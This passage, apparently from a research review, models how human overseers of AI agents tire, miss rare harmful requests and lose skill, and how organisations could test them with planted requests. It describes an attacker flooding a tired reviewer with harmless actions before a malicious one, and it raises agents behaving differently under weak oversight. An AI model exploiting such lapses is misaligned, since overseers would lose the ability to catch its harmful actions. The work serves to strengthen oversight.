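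The best schedule also depends on the overseer's job. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026) considers when a person should review a long piece of work that an AI system produces in stages. Its algorithm takes the number of stages, the number of reviews the person is willing to do, the share of the error that remains after each review, and the ratio of the burden of reading a long draft to the uncertainty in the AI system's work. A higher ratio favours earlier reviews. Our example has no such reason to favour early requests, because we assume the actions are separate and equally quick to review.

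### Existing models of a tiring reviewer

Turan's simulation is the closest published counterpart to the overseer model. It gives the reviewer a capacity *C*. The chance of correctly handling a dangerous action is 1 until the reviewer has dealt with *C* requests, then falls by two percentage points with each further request until it reaches 20%:

$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\ 1 - 0.02\,\max(0,\ \ell - C)\bigr)$$

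Here *ℓ* is the number of requests so far. The next table applies this formula to our example, with a capacity of 25 and breaks that reset the count.

| Design | Expected misses, two-state model | Expected misses, Turan's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 200 requests without a break | 0.57 | 1.24 |
| 50 requests without a break | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| 200 requests, with a break after every 25 | 0.41 | 0 |

Both models rank the designs in the same order, but the size of the benefit differs considerably between them. The zero is not believable because it comes from assuming that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake, which Turan acknowledges is optimistic.

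Turan used the formula to calculate how many actions a guard, an automatic filter that scores each action's risk, should send to a person. Sending too few lets dangerous actions through unseen, but sending too many tires the reviewer. With a capacity of 25, the best guard sent 64% of the 125 test actions for review, and 42% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent all 125, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. Turan notes that this pattern follows from the assumed fatigue curve, not from measurements of people.

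The shape of that curve also matters for security. In the simulation, when a very cautious guard sent 88% of harmless actions to the reviewer, an attacker who placed one malicious action after 50 harmless ones succeeded 40% of the time, and longer floods raised this towards 80%. When the guard sent only 26% of harmless actions, the attacker's success rate stayed at zero until the flood reached about 100 actions. In the two-state model, flooding could never raise the chance of a miss above 30%. Anyone using such a model for security would need to find out whether real overseers' performance levels off or keeps getting worse.

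In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) trained FALCON, a system that assigns each image in a series to either an AI classifier or a human expert who tires. It treats the problem as an MDP whose state includes how many images the expert has already handled, with limits on the expert's total share of the work. The simulated expert's accuracy rises at first and later declines. In one published example, it starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and then falls towards 70%.

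FALCON classified images more accurately than methods that assume constant human performance. It is a useful precedent for deciding which requests to send to the overseer, but it can't schedule breaks, because the modelled expert recovers only between sessions. FALCON also learns its strategy by trial and error instead of computing a guaranteed bound. Both methods would work on a small model like the two-state overseer, so a model checker could test whether the learned strategy is close to the best possible.

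### What formal methods already check about agents

Formal work on agents mostly examines the agent's plans and the software around it. The systems that Dantas and colleagues reviewed could verify plans of about 5 to 30 actions, but a realistic programming task may take hundreds. The overseer in our example is much easier to check. With 200 positions in the session, two attention states and a record of whether a miss has happened, the model has at most 800 states. Most of the difficulty would come from adding a detailed model of the agent.

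Tools can already check whether an agent's workflow includes a person at the right points. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts a workflow from the code that defines it and represents it as a graph, with human approval as one type of node. To check that every route to a sensitive tool passes through a person, the program deletes all the human nodes and searches from the workflow's starting node. If it can still reach the tool, the route it found is a counterexample. The check takes less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes.

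Of 18 workflows that the researchers wrote themselves, 55% violated a policy requiring human approval. This shows that the tool can find such faults, but not how common they are in practice. The method also needs a fixed workflow, whereas many agents decide what to do as they go. It represents the human as a node without modeling attention or error rate, so a workflow passes the check even if the person approves everything.

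Other tools estimate whether the agent itself is likely to become unsafe. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) learns a Markov chain from records of an agent's past runs. In its example of a household robot, the states record whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. While the robot works, PRISM uses its current state to compute the probability that it will stay safe. If the probability falls below a threshold, ProbGuard can stop the robot, warn it or alert a person.

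ProbGuard adds one to the count of every transition that makes physical sense, so that it doesn't treat unseen events as impossible. If the agent has left a state ten times and there are three possible next states, a next state that never occurred gets a probability of 1/13 instead of zero. This corrects a weakness of the driving-simulator model, but it can greatly overstate the probability of a rare event when there is little data. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues used only 30 runs per task. They calculate that a formal guarantee for the household tasks, with an error of at most 0.1 at 95% confidence, would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs.

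In simulated household tasks, the agent behaved unsafely in 41% of runs without ProbGuard. The strictest version that stopped the agent reduced this to 3%, but also cut task completion from 59% to 10%. When ProbGuard warned the agent and let it continue, 14% of runs were unsafe and 48% of tasks were completed.

False alarms would matter a lot if the warnings went to a person. In a separate test on simulated driving, ProbGuard raised no alarms on safe runs at a threshold of 0.3, but it flagged 75% of them at 0.5 and all of them at 0.7. A designer who chose the threshold without modelling the overseer might pick a strict one, and the needless requests could make the overseer miss the real danger. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes a related monitor that turns an agent's inputs and outputs into events in a probabilistic model. According to Dantas and colleagues, the monitor learns an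 MDP while the agent is running. They found only two systems that apply probabilistic model checking to agents' plans, ProbGuard and AgentGuard.

A third approach checks the agent's record against explicit rules. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to extract simple facts from the record and a logic solver to determine whether they satisfy the rules. In one example, an agent plans a trip to Paris with a budget of $800 and a rule that the hotel booking must start on the day the flight arrives. The agent spends $750 but books the hotel from 15 March for a flight that arrives on 16 March, so the solver rejects the plan. The system was 16.6% more accurate on average than a language model acting as the judge. Its conclusions still depend on the language model extracting the facts correctly, and the researchers measured accuracy against the majority vote of three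 AI models, not people. One of the three was also the judge model in the main tests.

Such a system could take routine checks away from the overseer, but it doesn't represent the overseer either. *The Oversight Game* (2025) does. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act or ask, and the human chooses whether to trust or oversee. But in its tests on tasks with software tools, a language model played the human, and the paper leaves tests with real overseers to future work.

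The existing tools could supply much of a combined model. Agentproof's graph would show where the workflow asks for approval, and a chain like ProbGuard's would describe what the agent tends to do between those points. The modeller would then replace each human node with the two-state overseer, carrying the attention state from one approval to the next. The data for the agent's chain would have to include runs in which somebody refused its requests, because runs with only approvals can't show what the agent does after a refusal.

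## Where do driver fatigue models fail to carry over?

Driver fatigue models describe an overseer's attention reasonably well, but attention is only part of the job. An overseer also has to understand commands, code and plans, may not learn of a missed problem for weeks, and depends on an agent whose output can distort the overseer's judgement. A modeller can represent most of these differences by adding states, which a model checker could easily handle, but much of the data those states require doesn't exist yet.

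### What carries over

An automated car and an AI agent both turn the person who used to do the work into a monitor. Faults are rare in both jobs, and people detect fewer of them as a session goes on. They also lose situation awareness, their grasp of what is happening and what it means. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which developers who used coding agents became "cognitively distant from the code they must review" and struggled to fix even simple problems. A modeller can therefore keep the core of a driver model, which is a set of attention states and the rates of moving between them.

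*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets four conditions for effective oversight. The person needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and the intention to do the job well. Attention comes under self-control, and the paper's example is a person whose job of watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind is bound to wander. Fatigue models describe lapses of attention in detail, but they mostly assume the person has enough knowledge, because a driver who sees a pedestrian in the road rarely has to work out whether to brake.

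### An alert overseer may not understand

People miss many errors in text and code even when reviewing is their main task. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians checked AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only a quarter to a third of the planted errors. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that coding agents should replace human inspection, cites research at Microsoft that found code reviews seldom catch deep logic errors. At Mozilla, 54% of code reviews missed bugs in changes that the reviewers approved, according to a study cited in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026).

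These figures don't separate lapses of attention from failures of understanding, but lapses alone would have to be very common to explain the physicians' results. The two-state overseer in the previous section catches 90% of harmful actions when attentive and 20% when disengaged. To catch only 30% overall, it would have to be disengaged 86% of the time.

The code that AI agents write is often simple. *When is Generated Code Difficult to Comprehend?* (2026) analysed 5,027 Python files from three agents and classed over 90% of the language constructs as basic. Working out what a change does elsewhere in the program is probably harder. *Rethinking Code Review* explains that review tools often don't show which other parts a change affects, and that bundled unrelated changes can hide the one that matters. For example, a command that deletes a folder is easy to read, but a reviewer can't judge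 it without knowing what else uses the folder.

A model of oversight needs a variable for the difficulty of the request as well as one for the state of the overseer. Suppose half of all harmful requests are plain, and an attentive overseer catches 90% of them at each look. The other half are obscure, and the overseer catches 10%. A second look would raise the average catch rate from 50% to only 59%, because most of the requests missed the first time are obscure and likely to be missed again. A model that ignored difficulty and treated errors as independent would predict 75%.

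*Errors in visual search* found a similar pattern in simpler tasks. When targets were clearly visible, misses were almost entirely random, and more time and attention might prevent them. People were more likely to miss hard-to-see targets consistently. Drawing attention to those targets reduced the consistent misses somewhat, which suggests that highlighting the risky part of a request could help more than asking the overseer to read it again.

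### What eye tracking can detect

Gaze data is very useful to the Safe-SCAD controller because a driver who is looking at a phone can't see the road. A similar controller for an overseer could detect that nobody is reading a request, but would have difficulty detecting that the reader has misunderstood it. Even in mammography, where the target is visible on the screen, *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream* cites estimates that only 24–36% of misses occur because the radiologist didn't search the right area. Drivers can also look at a hazard without registering it, so the two cases differ only in degree.

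A model should therefore treat gaze as evidence only of attention. Constant attention is of limited use to an overseer who can recognise only half of the harmful actions, as the previous section's example showed.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest questioning overseers at high-stakes moments, for example by asking what assumption an approval rests on. The answers would be better evidence of understanding than gaze, but each question interrupts the work.

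### Rare targets are easier to miss

Hazards in driving experiments are often far more frequent than an AI agent's harmful actions are likely to be. Participants in the DeepTake study faced 45 takeover events in about an hour, whereas an overseer might answer thousands of requests between harmful actions. This matters because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in the original experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, misses rose from 7% to 30% as the share of displays containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

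Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether the effect occurs in a hospital. Over nine months they slipped 100 mammograms, 50 of which showed cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists, gradually enough that only about 1% of the scans in the workflow showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 scans in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. They knew the laboratory session was an experiment, so rarity was not the only difference, but Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should if anything have been more motivated when they believed the patients were real.

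Adding reviewers doesn't always solve the problem. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found the effect in groups of annotators as well as in individuals. Combining more judgements reduced misses in most conditions, but not in one where only 10% of items were targets and individuals missed more than half of them. If three independent reviewers each miss 55% of targets, a majority vote misses 57%. Letting any one reviewer block an action would avoid this but would cause more needless refusals.

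Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, while their ability to tell targets from distractors hardly changed. This reluctance rose by an average of 1.80 standard deviations, which is very large but probably an overestimate, because the smaller studies tended to report bigger effects. Most of the experiments put targets in 2–5% of trials and few went below 1%, so applying the results to a harmful action that occurs once in 10,000 requests would be an extrapolation.

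The hospital results fit this explanation only partly. If the radiologists had only become more reluctant to report cancer, the standard signal detection model predicts that their false alarm rate would have fallen from 27% to about 10%, but it fell to 20%. They may also have become worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue, though the 20% figure is imprecise because the hospital part of the study included only 50 cancer-free scans.

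Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, propose another explanation. They asked 60 people to search for a letter T among Ls, with a target in either 10% or 50% of displays, and to report regularly whether their minds had wandered. Mind-wandering accounted for most of the effect in the majority of analyses. If mind-wandering is the cause, a modeller should make attention lapse more often when harmful actions are rare, and breaks could help. If reluctance is the cause, the modeller should lower the catch rate in both attention states, and breaks would help little.

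Under either explanation, the catch rate depends on how common harmful actions are. Wolfe's figures imply 35 misses in 1,000 displays when half contain a target, and 3 when 1% do. A model that kept the miss rate at 7% would predict only 0.7 misses in the second case. At these miss rates, making harmful actions 50 times rarer reduces the number of misses by a factor of only about 12.

Automatic checks can raise or lower the overseer's catch rate. A filter that approves routine requests makes harmful ones a larger share of what the overseer reviews, which should make them easier to notice. A classifier that blocks dangerous actions makes those that still reach the overseer rarer and easier to miss.

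Driver models need this correction too. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies showing that drivers notice fewer road hazards when hazards are rare, and describes the effect as particularly hard to eliminate.

### Misses that stay hidden

A driver who misses a hazard often finds out within seconds, but an overseer who approves a harmful action may notice nothing unusual afterwards. The harm can stay hidden for months, as it did with the false police tip.

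A model of oversight needs a state for harm that nobody has noticed yet, and a rate at which people discover it. Suppose our overseer works one session a day and misses 0.57 harmful actions per session, and each miss takes an average of 30 working days to surface. About 17 misses would then be undiscovered at any time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes "contamination", in which an agent keeps the result of an error and reuses it later, so the damage from a miss can grow until somebody finds it.

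Hidden misses also affect what overseers learn about their own performance. Caruso and colleagues found a larger low-prevalence effect when people received feedback after every trial, perhaps because the feedback kept confirming that no target had been there. In a road-hazard detection experiment they cite, the effect appeared only with feedback. Overseers usually get no explicit feedback, which might weaken the effect. But an approved action that seems to work also serves as confirmation, even when the overseer has missed a problem. It is unclear which influence is stronger.

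### Pausing is easier than undoing

An agent can usually wait for an answer, so the overseer model can drop the deadline that is central to a takeover model. But extra time doesn't guarantee a thorough check. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in vigilance experiments are brief, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. Even so, the radiologists in the hospital experiment missed 30% of the cancers.

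The model needs a cost for the overseer's time in place of a deadline. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates how long a sensible person would spend checking a draft by an AI system. Let *q* be the chance that the draft contains an error, *κ* the average number of minutes needed to find an error that is there, *R* the minutes needed to repair it, and *c* the cost, also in minutes, if it gets through. The chance of overlooking an error after *V* minutes is e<sup>−*V*/*κ*</sup>, and the best checking time is

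$$V = \kappa \ln\!\left(\frac{q\,(c-R)}{\kappa}\right)$$

or zero if this is negative. Lijo's example uses *κ* = 5, *R* = 10 and *c* = 600. If 1% of drafts contain an error, the best checking time is only 50 seconds. If an error costs 100 times as much, it rises to 24 minutes. An irreversible action may therefore deserve far more checking than a reversible one, even if the two approval requests look alike.

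A Level 3 car whose driver doesn't respond can usually stop before it hits anything, but stopping an agent doesn't undo any irreversible action it has already taken. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* lists effects that remain after a system is restored as a separate kind of problem. For example, restoring a database from a backup doesn't recall emails the agent has already sent to customers. Even a pause can do harm if it leaves a job half finished, such as moving records between systems.

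The model outlined in the previous section already separates reversible from irreversible changes, but it also needs to represent how hard the reversible ones are to undo, which may increase with time. For irreversible actions, any equivalent of stopping the car has to happen before the action takes effect. For instance, a payment system could hold each payment for a day, or refuse it unless the overseer responds.

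### Errors that depend on the agent and the overseer

Most driver models treat the hazard and the driver's chance of noticing it as separate. But an agent produces both the error and much of the evidence the overseer uses to judge it. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took fluent writing or citations as signs that an AI system's answer was accurate. Lijo cites an experiment with consultants on a task slightly beyond the AI system's abilities. Consultants who used the system were faster than those who worked without it, but 19 percentage points less likely to be right.

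Even a perfectly rational overseer's catch rate would depend on the agent. The next table applies Lijo's formula, using the costs from his example, to an overseer who knows the agent's error rate.

| Agent's error rate | Checking time | Share of errors missed | Errors let through per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 8% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 42% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 85% | 8.5 |
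| 0.5% | None | 100% | 5 |

As the agent improves, the overseer checks less, so the number of errors that get through stays the same until checking is no longer worthwhile. A model with a fixed catch rate would wrongly predict that when the agent's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, the number of errors that get through falls by 80%.

The greater danger is an update that makes the agent worse without the overseer noticing. If the error rate rose from 2% back to 10% and the overseer still checked for 4.3 minutes, 42 errors per 1,000 tasks would get through instead of 8.5. Lijo tested this kind of misplaced trust on an AI reviewer that checked briefs each containing nine figures. When he told the reviewer that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of its true value, it checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. People may respond differently, and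 even the AI reviewer didn't follow the formula closely, because it switched abruptly between more and less checking instead of adjusting gradually.

Changing the agent can also change the kind of error. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared five coding agents and found that, on several measures of code quality and later maintenance, they differed more from one another than agents did from humans. Overall accuracy doesn't capture such differences. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points, but to reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

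A catch rate measured with one agent may be wrong for its successor, even if the two are equally accurate. The model should let the rate vary with the agent's version and the overseer's trust, and use a wide range for untested versions. A capable agent might also act differently when its overseer is watching poorly, so the model should treat the agent's behavior as a worst-case choice instead of assigning it a fixed probability.

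### Skill that fades over months

Fatigue models cover hours or days and usually assume that rest restores a person's full ability. But overseers who no longer do the work themselves may gradually lose the skill to judge it. The clearest measurements of this loss come from doctors who use AI to spot polyps during colonoscopies.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies performed without AI, in the three months before and the three months after the clinics introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4% after. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the season could explain part of the drop.

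In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before that period and 27.2% afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper also cites a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline.

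The results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI with other patients when the researchers measured their unaided performance, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear after AI use ends. Most overseers of AI agents, like the Polish doctors, keep using AI. They might lose even more skill, because the doctors in both studies still examined every patient themselves, while an overseer may stop writing code almost entirely.

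To represent this, the model needs a skill variable that changes slowly and carries over between sessions. Suppose our attentive overseer's catch rate fell from 90% to 71%, a drop of about a fifth, like the one in the Polish detection rate. Expected misses in a session of 200 requests would rise from 0.57 to 0.85. This increase is larger than the 0.16 misses that seven breaks prevented, and breaks would not restore the skill. Regular practice without the agent might, but a modeller would need to know how much practice it takes.

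### Can extra states fix the model?

Difficulty, trust, skill and the other missing factors could be added to the driver models as variables without making them too large to check. The two-state model had at most 800 states. Adding three levels each of difficulty, trust and skill, a record of whether the current action is reversible, and a count of up to five undiscovered harms would raise that maximum to about 259,000. Model checkers have handled models with more than ten billion states.

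Estimating the probabilities is much harder. With two attention states and three levels each of difficulty, trust and skill, the model needs 54 separate catch rates. Estimating one of these to within 10 percentage points, at 95% confidence, can take about 96 known harmful requests. All 54 would take about 5,200, roughly five times as many as in Anthropic's planted-command experiment. If an organisation kept harmful requests rare by planting one in every 100, it would need about 520,000 requests in total, or 2,600 sessions. Planting them more often would be quicker but would make them easier to notice. Evans and colleagues spread their mammograms over nine months to avoid this.

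A modeller could reduce the 54 rates to eight numbers by assuming that each factor multiplies the catch rate by a fixed amount, but that assumption would need testing. Shaikh and Krishnan faced the same difficulty when they had to guess how terrain and driving time combine to cause fatigue.

The available evidence also varies greatly from one addition to the next.

| Addition to the model | Data needed | Evidence so far |
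|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the request | Catch rates of alert overseers for different kinds of request | Studies of code and medical review that don't separate alertness from understanding |
| Rarity of harm | Catch rates when harmful actions are as rare as in real use | Many visual search experiments, but few below 1% |
| Undiscovered harm | Time from each miss to its discovery | Individual incidents |
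| Reversibility | Cost of undoing each kind of action after different delays | Records and tests of an organisation's own systems |
| Trust and agent version | Catch rates before and after updates | Indirect evidence from consultants and AI reviewers |
| Skill | Repeated tests of the same people over months | Conflicting studies of endoscopists |

Reversibility is the easiest to add, because engineers can test whether a backup works or a payment can be recalled. Undiscovered harm is among the hardest, because records of past misses leave out those that nobody has found. Trust and skill are also difficult, because the modeller can't observe them directly. A model with three levels of trust is of little use if nobody can tell which level an overseer has reached. Wang and Pinto report that different ways of measuring workload, another hidden state, often give conflicting results.

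A modeller who lacks data can still use a range. Suppose we know only that our overseer, when attentive, catches between 50% and 90% of harmful actions. Expected misses per session then lie between 0.57 and 1.16 without breaks, and between 0.41 and 1.09 with a break after every 25 requests. Breaks help at every catch rate in this range, but they prevent 0.16 misses at 90% and only 0.07 at 50%, so keeping overseers alert helps less when they have a poorer understanding of the actions they review.

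## How could a model of an overseer be tested and kept current?

An organisation could measure how often its overseers miss harmful requests by planting known ones among the real ones. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, by projecting images of bombs and guns onto X-rays of passengers' bags. If an overseer catches 59 planted requests in a row, we can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 5% of such requests. The miss rate may change when the agent or the interface changes, so the organisation has to keep testing and run the model checker again when the measured rate shifts. The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems from December 2027, but it sets no measurable level of attention.

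### Fictional threats in real baggage

The airports' technique, threat image projection, has produced far more data than any test of AI overseers. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyses 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The system had a library of about 1,000 threat pictures and added one, at a random position, to 2.9% of bags. A screener who suspected a threat pressed a button, and the system immediately showed whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener checked the bag again without the picture. Otherwise, staff inspected the bag.

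A screener's score depends partly on luck, because some pictures are harder to spot than others. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. At this airport, about 100 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. Multiplying the number of projections by *k* changes a reliability of *r* to

$$\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

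so 200 projections would give about 0.82. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if the score has consequences for the individual. This became harder to reach as hit rates rose and most scores bunched near the top. By the last half-year, it took 324 projections, and 82% of screeners had seen fewer than that.

The airport also covertly sent people through security with real prohibited items. Screeners with better projection scores did better in these tests too, so the scores are informative about performance with real items. But screeners caught only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they caught of the fictional ones. A modeller who used the projection scores directly would underestimate how often screeners miss real items.

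One likely reason is that some projections look fake. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projections. The ratings implied that 34% contained a visible artefact or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where nobody would try to hide one.

### Planting harmful requests

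An approval interface could do much the same. An organisation could continually plant fake commands like those in Anthropic's experiment and tell overseers that it does this, but not when.

A planted request has to fit what the agent is doing. A command to delete a customer database while the agent is editing a web page is the equivalent of the gun on the purse. More realistic cases could come from the organisation's own incidents, such as an agent cancelling a job with a similar name to the intended one. The organisation also needs to keep replacing its test cases, as the airport did by changing at least 10% of its library each year. *Covert Testing*, an archived page from the US Transportation Security Administration, explains that testers there start again with harder tests once officers learn to spot the old ones.

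An overseer can't be judged only on how many planted requests they catch, because one who refuses everything catches them all. Buser and colleagues could not measure false alarms, because many rejected bags broke minor rules, for example on liquids. It is similarly hard to tell whether an overseer was wrong to refuse an agent's request, so an organisation should also plant requests that look unusual but are known to be harmless.

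Telling overseers whether a request was a test can also mislead them. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no fictional threat. An overseer who refuses a real request might likewise approve it after learning that it wasn't a test. The interface could require a written reason before anyone reverses a refusal. It should still reveal a planted request soon after the overseer refuses it. Otherwise, the overseer may halt the project or lose trust in an agent that did nothing wrong.

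### How many catches are enough?

If an overseer misses a share *m* of planted requests, the chance of catching *n* in a row is (1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup>, assuming that the results are independent. To claim with 95% confidence that *m* is below some limit, we need a run so long that an overseer at the limit would achieve it at most 5% of the time:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-m)}$$

For a limit of 5%, this gives 58.4, which rounds up to 59. The table also shows how many cases are needed if the overseer misses one or two.

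| Claim about the miss rate | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

If one request in every 100 were planted, our overseer would see two planted requests in a session of 200. It would take 30 sessions to see 59 of them and 150 sessions to see 299.

A good overseer who misses only 2% of harmful requests has just a 30% chance of passing the shortest test, which requires catching 59 in a row. Using 124 cases and allowing two misses raises that chance to 55%. The organisation must fix the number of cases in advance, because almost any overseer would eventually pass if testing continued until a run of 59 appeared.

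The result also applies only to the conditions tested. Fifty-nine catches in the first ten minutes of a session provide no evidence about the last ten. If 59 people catch one request each, the result puts an upper bound on the group's average miss rate, but one of them might still miss half of the harmful requests they review.

### Planting changes the overseer's job

Planting harmful requests makes them more common and therefore easier to notice. If one real request in 10,000 is harmful and the organisation plants one in every 100, the overseer sees harmful requests about 100 times as often.

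Airports want this effect, and use projections partly to keep screeners alert. The measured miss rate can be realistic as long as the planting continues. If an organisation ran a three-month trial, put the result in its model and stopped planting, the rate would be too optimistic. To find out how much the frequency of planting matters, the organisation could plant one request in 50 for some overseers, one in 200 for others and one in 1,000 for the rest. The last group would need 59,000 requests to produce 59 cases, so a reliable answer for very rare harm would still require a very large number of requests.

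### Measuring how long a lapse lasts

The two-state model needs estimates of how long a lapse lasts and how often overseers miss requests. Planting some requests in pairs can help with the first. In our earlier example, an overseer well into a session has a 30% chance of missing any given request. If the overseer misses one planted request, the chance of missing another immediately afterwards is 61%, because the first miss suggests a lapse that is probably still going on. The chance falls to 38% if the second planted request comes 20 requests later, and to 31% if it comes 50 later.

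An organisation could compare its own results with this pattern. If misses don't cluster at all, lapses are very short or the misses have another cause. If they cluster just as strongly 50 requests apart, some overseers or sessions are probably worse than others throughout, and the model needs different types of overseer. The interface must not show the first miss until the overseer has answered the second request. About 100 pairs would produce about 30 first misses, enough to tell 61% from 30% but not to estimate the length of a lapse precisely.

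The organisation should also record the workload at each test. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which screeners who inspected more than 5.4 images a minute had a hit rate that fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. The hit rate stayed stable for screeners with a lower workload. If overseers behave similarly, the model's drift rate should rise with the number of requests per minute.

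### Response times and other indirect signals

Planted requests provide only a few results per session, whereas the interface can record every click. The most obvious signal is response time. An overseer who approves a 300-line change in two seconds has not read it, but one who takes five minutes may have read it carefully or taken a break.

Moderate changes in speed are harder to interpret. In a 2023 field study, Buser and colleagues let 22 screeners work for up to an hour at a time. The screeners worked faster as a session went on, whatever the workload, but their hit rate fell only when the workload was high. An alarm based on speed would therefore have gone off in many sessions in which detection had not declined.

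Other signals have similar limits. If an overseer never opens the details of a request, and the summary leaves out the name of the file to be deleted, they can't have checked which file it was. If they do open the details, that shows only that the information was on the screen, not that they read it. Reversals, in which someone approves an action and later undoes it, reveal some misses. But few reversals could mean that the agent made few mistakes or that nobody found them.

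Planted requests can show how strongly a signal indicates disengagement. Suppose we estimate from them that overseers answer unusually fast 60% of the time when disengaged and 20% when attentive. If overseers are disengaged two sevenths of the time, a fast answer raises the estimated chance of disengagement from 29% to 55%. That might justify a short pause before the next irreversible action, but it isn't strong enough evidence for a reprimand.

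### Privacy and working to the metric

Logs of response times and opened documents amount to detailed surveillance of employees, and eye tracking would be more intrusive. Planted requests need less personal data, because the organisation has to record only the request, the time and the answer. It could store the answers under random codes instead of names. Pooling all overseers' answers would protect privacy better but hide differences between overseers.

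Measurement can also change behaviour for the worse. European airports give extra training to screeners who score below a minimum, and some reward or penalise screeners according to their scores. Riz à Porta and colleagues point out that screeners may then look for the visual flaws of projections instead of for prohibited items. Overseers could similarly learn to recognise planted requests. They may also wait before clicking if managers set a minimum response time, or open documents without reading them if managers count opened documents.

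Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting an AI system's output quickly instead of examining it critically. Overseers who are paid by the number of tasks they complete may therefore miss planted requests. To keep the data useful for the model, it would be better to use the results to change workloads, training and interfaces, and to keep them separate from pay.

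### Watching the assumptions

A model-checking result is valid only while its assumptions are true, so the organisation should record those assumptions and decide how to check each one. The record for our two-state overseer might look like this.

| Assumption | What to watch |
|---|---|
| 1% of requests are harmful | Harm found later, and expert audits of random approved requests |
| An attentive overseer catches 90% | Planted requests early in a session |
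| A lapse lasts 20 requests on average | Pairs of planted requests |
| A session has 200 requests | The interface's log |
| The agent and interface stay the same | Release records |

With no breaks, the model predicted 0.57 misses per session. If the organisation had set a limit of 0.6, even a small rise in harmful requests, from 1% to 1.1%, would push the prediction over it.

*Run-Time Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking* (Filieri, Ghezzi and Tamburrelli, 2011) considers how to recheck models of software while it is running, because its components, usage and surroundings change unpredictably. The paper notes that traditional model-checking tools may not be suitable for this without changes. Speed is unlikely to be a problem for a model with at most 800 states, but it is harder to notice promptly when one of the model's numbers is wrong.

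The usual way to update an estimate is to combine new data with old, which works badly after a sudden change. Suppose 200 past tests gave a miss rate of 10%, and an update to the agent then raises the true rate to 30%. After 50 more tests with 15 misses, the combined estimate is (20 + 15)/250, or 14%. Even after 200 new tests it is only 20%, and the model checker would be using a figure that is far too low the whole time.

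*Interval Change-Point Detection for Runtime Probabilistic Model Checking* (Zhao, Calinescu and colleagues, 2020) addresses this problem for software and other monitored systems. The method sets a range for each estimate and for how many past observations that estimate should count as. The estimate's range normally narrows as data arrive. If the data conflict with the estimate, its range widens, which triggers a fuller search for the time of the change.

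For example, suppose the starting range for the miss rate is 8–12%, weighted as if it came from 50 to 200 past tests. If 100 new tests produce 10 misses, the range narrows to 8.7–11.3%. If they produce 30 misses, it widens to 15.3–24%, and the program then estimates when the rate changed and computes a new starting range. Checking the width takes almost no time, so the program can do it after every observation. In the researchers' experiments, the method handled a wide range of sudden changes.

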